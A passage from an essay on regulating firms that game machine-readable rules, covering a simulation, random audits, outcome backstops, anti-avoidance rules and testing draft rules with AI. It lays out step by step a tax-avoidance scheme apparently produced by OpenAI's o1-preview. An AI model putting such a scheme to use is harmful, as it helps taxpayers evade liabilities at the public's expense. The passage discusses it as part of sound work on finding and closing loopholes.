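where the term in the sum is 1 for a firm that meets the condition and 0 for any other. The limit starts at 0.58 and $\epsilon$ is 0.045, so at first a firm counts if its risk is between 0.535 and 0.58.

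The simulation also calculates the same share from the regulator's risk scores, because those scores can mislead. If every factory in a district emitted 95 units of pollution and the limit was 100, a crude meter that was often wrong by 20 units would give scattered readings, few of them near the limit. If officials replaced the meter with an accurate one, it would put every factory at 95, and they might conclude that the factories had moved closer to the limit when only the meter had changed. Machine-readable rules can make a regulator's measurements more accurate in the same way. An earlier version of the simulation could produce this false impression, so Xufeng He rebuilt it to track firms' real conduct separately.

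| Regime | Firms really just inside the limit | Share according to the regulator's scores | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed rules | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable, fixed rules | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rules with regular revision | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rules revised by a learning algorithm | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Regular revision plus random audits and an outcome backstop | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

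Making fixed rules machine-readable moved more firms up to the limit and raised harm by about 15%. The regulator's scores showed almost three times as much movement as actually occurred.

The regime in the last row varied audit rates at random without raising the expected number of audits. It also had an outcome backstop, a rule that triggers review when harm occurs, even if the firm met every formal requirement. In a separate set of 12 runs, removing the backstop raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. Harm was 0.196 with a third more audits but neither safeguard.

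These safeguards only brought harm back to roughly its level under vague rules, and slightly more firms still sat close to the limit. Xufeng He invented the costs, profits and harms of each strategy, so the numbers don't describe any real industry. Much of the extra gaming depends on assuming that machine-readable rules make firms adjust faster and copy each other more. When machine-readable rules only made the regulator's measurements more precise, the real share of firms near the limit was 0.376, barely higher than under vague rules.

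### Choosing whom to inspect at random

Randomness did little in the simulation, but it mattered a good deal in Chile's fish markets. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, while the fish breed. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) gives fuller results from the field experiment in which vendors hid their hake most when inspections were frequent and predictable. The researchers sent trained shoppers to check which stalls would still sell hake. Unpredictable inspections cut the share that would by 19 percentage points. Inspections on a fixed timetable cut it by 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The evidence that less frequent inspections worked better is much weaker, because that difference could easily be due to chance.

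In Chile, letters asking households not to buy hake in September reduced open sales of fresh hake by 13 points, compared with 18 points for inspections. Vendors can't avoid a drop in demand by predicting when inspectors will come. The government later expanded the letter campaign.

Random selection sends inspectors to many places with few problems. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied American workplace-safety inspections that the government had assigned at random. Each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The paper estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated that targeted inspections were three times as effective as random ones.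 However, the American estimate is for a targeting formula that firms had not yet had a chance to learn.

A regulator can combine targeted and random inspections. Suppose it can visit 1,000 of 10,000 firms. If it visits the 700 that look most dangerous and 300 picked at random from the rest, a firm that has learned to look safe still has about a 3% chance of a visit. That chance alone deters a violation only if the fine is more than about 31 times the gain, but the regulator can also learn from the random visits what its risk formula is missing.

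Gathering this information burdens firms and taxpayers who did nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office inside the IRS, calls people in the agency's random audits "guinea pigs", even when they have complied fully. The burden may be modest for most businesses. McCombs School of Business' *Audits Can Bring Bad News or Benefits to Small Businesses* describes a study of 2,508 small companies that the IRS audited at random. Those that had paid the right tax saw little change on average. A Department of Labor summary of an earlier study of random safety inspections reports no sign of job losses.

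Audits can also reduce compliance. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* found that British taxpayers who passed a random audit complied less afterwards, while those who failed complied more. Perhaps the first group learned how little the authority could check. Doing more audits cheaply by mail may not help. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports that an American audit costs an average of $6,418 in person and $564 by mail. In-person audits raised the tax that self-employed people reported by 21–42% over the next two years. Mail audits that began before the next year's return was due lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second.

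It would be fair to compensate people for the burden of random audits. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, proposals at a 1995 congressional hearing included paying those picked for the audits, or waiving any tax and penalties the audits uncovered. Payment seems better, because a waiver would benefit only those who had underpaid.

### Acting on harm when a firm has met the rules

Since 1966, American car-safety law has let the government order a recall of cars with a dangerous defect even if they meet every federal standard. In 1978 Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar cars because their fuel tanks could catch fire when the cars were hit from behind, although no federal rear-impact standard had applied when Ford built them.

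Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system can comply with the rules and still be subject to action. If a national authority finds that such a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the operator to remove the risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 82* page. The authority can act before anyone is hurt. No authority appears to have used the power yet.

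A backstop is harder to game than a threshold when the easiest way to avoid triggering it is to do less harm. But someone has to notice the harm, as the unreported purchases of American dialysis clinics showed. Firms may also shift to harms that nobody measures. In Xufeng He's simulation, the strategy that relied most on loopholes rose slightly under the backstop, from 11.4% to 12.6% of choices.

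False alarms are another problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms are doing serious harm, and a regulator's data flag 80% of them and 5% of the others. The regulator would flag 40 of the harmful firms and about 48 of the others. Automatic liability would punish too many firms by mistake, which supports Xufeng He's advice that a backstop should lead to a review or a closer audit, with notice, reasons and a right to challenge the decision.

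### General anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities have the most experience with firms that game the rules. A general anti-avoidance rule lets them cancel a tax advantage even when every step of the scheme was legal.

The United States wrote its version, the economic substance doctrine, into the tax code in 2010, after decades of court decisions. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax and have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. If it fails, the taxpayer owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the return didn't disclose the transaction. The British rule, introduced in 2013, covers arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", and an independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority acts. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a scheme that paid employees in gold.

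Such a rule might catch schemes that nobody had foreseen, including an apparently new one that OpenAI's o1-preview produced for Blair-Stanek and colleagues. In this scheme, a taxpayer joins an investment fund that makes two offsetting bets. Suppose one gains $100 and the other loses $100. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, so the taxpayer can deduct a $90 loss. Other investors then put in money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 30%, and the fund sells the winning bet. The taxpayer reports a gain of only $30 and has a net deduction of $60, although the bets cancelled out.

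Congress has a specific rule against using opposite bets to create tax losses, but this scheme avoids it by closing both bets in the same year. A court might still disregard the scheme for lack of economic substance. The expert who approved it had judged it only against the legal texts supplied to the model. A firm considering the scheme would also have to predict how a judge would see its purpose.

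That uncertainty is the main drawback of these rules, because a company with an unusual but genuine transaction faces it too. The British wording reduces this risk by catching only schemes that no reasonable person could defend, but it also lets milder avoidance through. There is little evidence of how much avoidance such rules prevent, because schemes that nobody tries leave no record.

### Broad standards in place of sharp thresholds

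If a rule has a sharp threshold, a firm can stop just short of it. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train has extra duties, because the law presumes that the model could cause widespread harm. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks for ways around the Act, cites criticism that developers can game such thresholds. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission impose the same duties for a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer that stays just below the threshold therefore can't be sure of avoiding those duties.

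Standards like this work against firms' forecasts only while their application is hard to predict, and AI could make it easier to predict. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that 61 American federal judges had taken, which asked which of two states' laws governed a car accident. One of the states capped damages. Some judges received a rule, which pointed to the state where the accident happened, and others received a standard, which pointed to the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Under the precedents supplied, that was the state where both people lived.

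GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so only 52% of the time. If a regulator used such a model to apply its standards, a firm with the same model could presumably predict the results about as easily as it could with a threshold. Human judges would have been much harder to predict, and a firm that relied on GPT-5's answers would have predicted their decisions correctly only about half the time.

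The test is limited evidence about standards because its designers gave it one correct answer, whereas many real standards, such as a duty to act "fairly", leave more room for judgment. Posner and Saran also accept that some judges may have been using the discretion a standard gives them.

### Revising the rules often

American controls on AI chips show how hard it is for a regulator to move its thresholds before firms adapt to them. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia soon offered a version of its chip with slower connections. The government changed the test a year later, Nvidia designed another chip to fit it, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that one too. Each revision took a year or more and gave Nvidia a new specification to design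 around.

Revising rules faster may not solve this. In Xufeng He's simulation, regular updates lowered consumer harm from 0.202 to 0.194 but had almost no effect on the share of firms near the limit. The learning algorithm did better on both, but it scored about 15 times as high on the index of rule changes as the regime with random audits and a backstop. A real firm would struggle to plan a factory under rules that changed so much, and the harm measure doesn't include that difficulty.

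### Larger fines for conduct that is harder to catch

If a regulator catches one violation in ten, a fine of ten times the gain makes violating unprofitable on average. American antitrust law similarly lets victims of a cartel claim three times their losses. If firms have forecasts, the fine has to be larger, about three times as large in the earlier example with an 80% accurate forecaster.

Large multiples soon reach practical and legal limits. A company can't pay more than it owns. Courts can also reject excessive penalties. In 1998 the US Supreme Court struck down the seizure of $357,144 from a man who had failed to report taking it out of the country, because the penalty was "grossly disproportional" to the offence. A court might more readily accept a larger fine for a firm that had deliberately timed its violations to avoid inspectors, since that makes the offence worse.

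Heavier fines also do nothing about gaming unless some other rule, such as a general anti-avoidance rule, makes it punishable. In the simulation, open rule-breaking under fixed, machine-readable rules fell from 55.5% with low penalties to 48.5% with high penalties. But these rules drew more firms to the edge of the limit when penalties were high. Some firms may have moved from just outside the limit to just inside it.

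### Testing a draft rule on AI

Liu and colleagues, whose trained model rediscovered many historical loopholes, propose that governments use the same method on new rules before they take effect. An agency would reward a model for finding profitable plans that comply with the draft. Experts would pick out the plans that would work, and the agency would redraft the rule and repeat the test.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues have a similar aim for tax. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes a planned tool called Shelter Check, which would let officials, legislators and courts find schemes before tax advisers do. The researchers have given all 36 strategies in their test to the IRS but published only five, so as not to help people avoid tax. Fratrič and colleagues hope instead that a larger version of their search program will expose unknown schemes to the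 public. Publishing a scheme puts pressure on a slow legislature, but it also means any taxpayer can try the scheme until the gap is closed.

Expert time would probably limit how much testing an agency could do, since each of the 36 tax strategies took an expert at least nine hours to construct and check. AI can't yet be trusted to rank strategies in an expert's place. When three 2025 models graded AI-written strategies, their rankings correlated with the expert's at only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Newer models may be better judges.

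Redrafting can also go on for a long time, because new patches can prompt new workarounds, as they did in SocioHack. An agency would do better to address what makes a trick work. For example, a company might split in two to escape a duty on firms with 100 or more workers. It could get around a ban on splitting within a year of the rule taking effect by splitting earlier, but splitting wouldn't help it if the agency counted all workers under the same owner.

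Firms can run the same test on the published draft, and by the time the rule takes effect they may have better models than the agency used. The agency would therefore need to repeat the test after adoption. No regulator appears to have published results from such a test on a real draft, so its value outside simulations is unknown.

### What should an honest firm be able to foresee?

The fairness objection is strongest against vague or constantly changing law. A firm that can't tell what the law requires may give up a useful product or pay lawyers for an answer that turns out to be wrong, and small firms can least afford either. Random inspection is easier to justify because the standard can stay public. Xufeng He recommends that regulators choose whom to review at random but never randomise the legal requirement.

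Clear rules can also hurt honest firms, if rivals that game those rules can undercut them. One compromise is to give certainty to firms that stay well inside the limit and apply a broader standard only near it. With a pollution limit of 100, for instance, a factory emitting less than 80 could be exempt from further review, while one emitting between 80 and 100 would face a review if people nearby fell ill. Some harmless factories would cut emissions more than they needed to, but every factory could plan around a level it knew was safe from review.

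Regulators could also answer companies' questions in advance. The British tax authority doesn't offer formal clearance under its general anti-avoidance rule, so a company with an unusual transaction has to rely on its advisers. A clearance service would help honest companies most, though others could use it to find out how much avoidance the authority would accept. AI may provide a cheaper substitute, given how reliably GPT-5 applied the standard in Posner and Saran's test. But a human judge could still rule against a company that followed the AI's advice.
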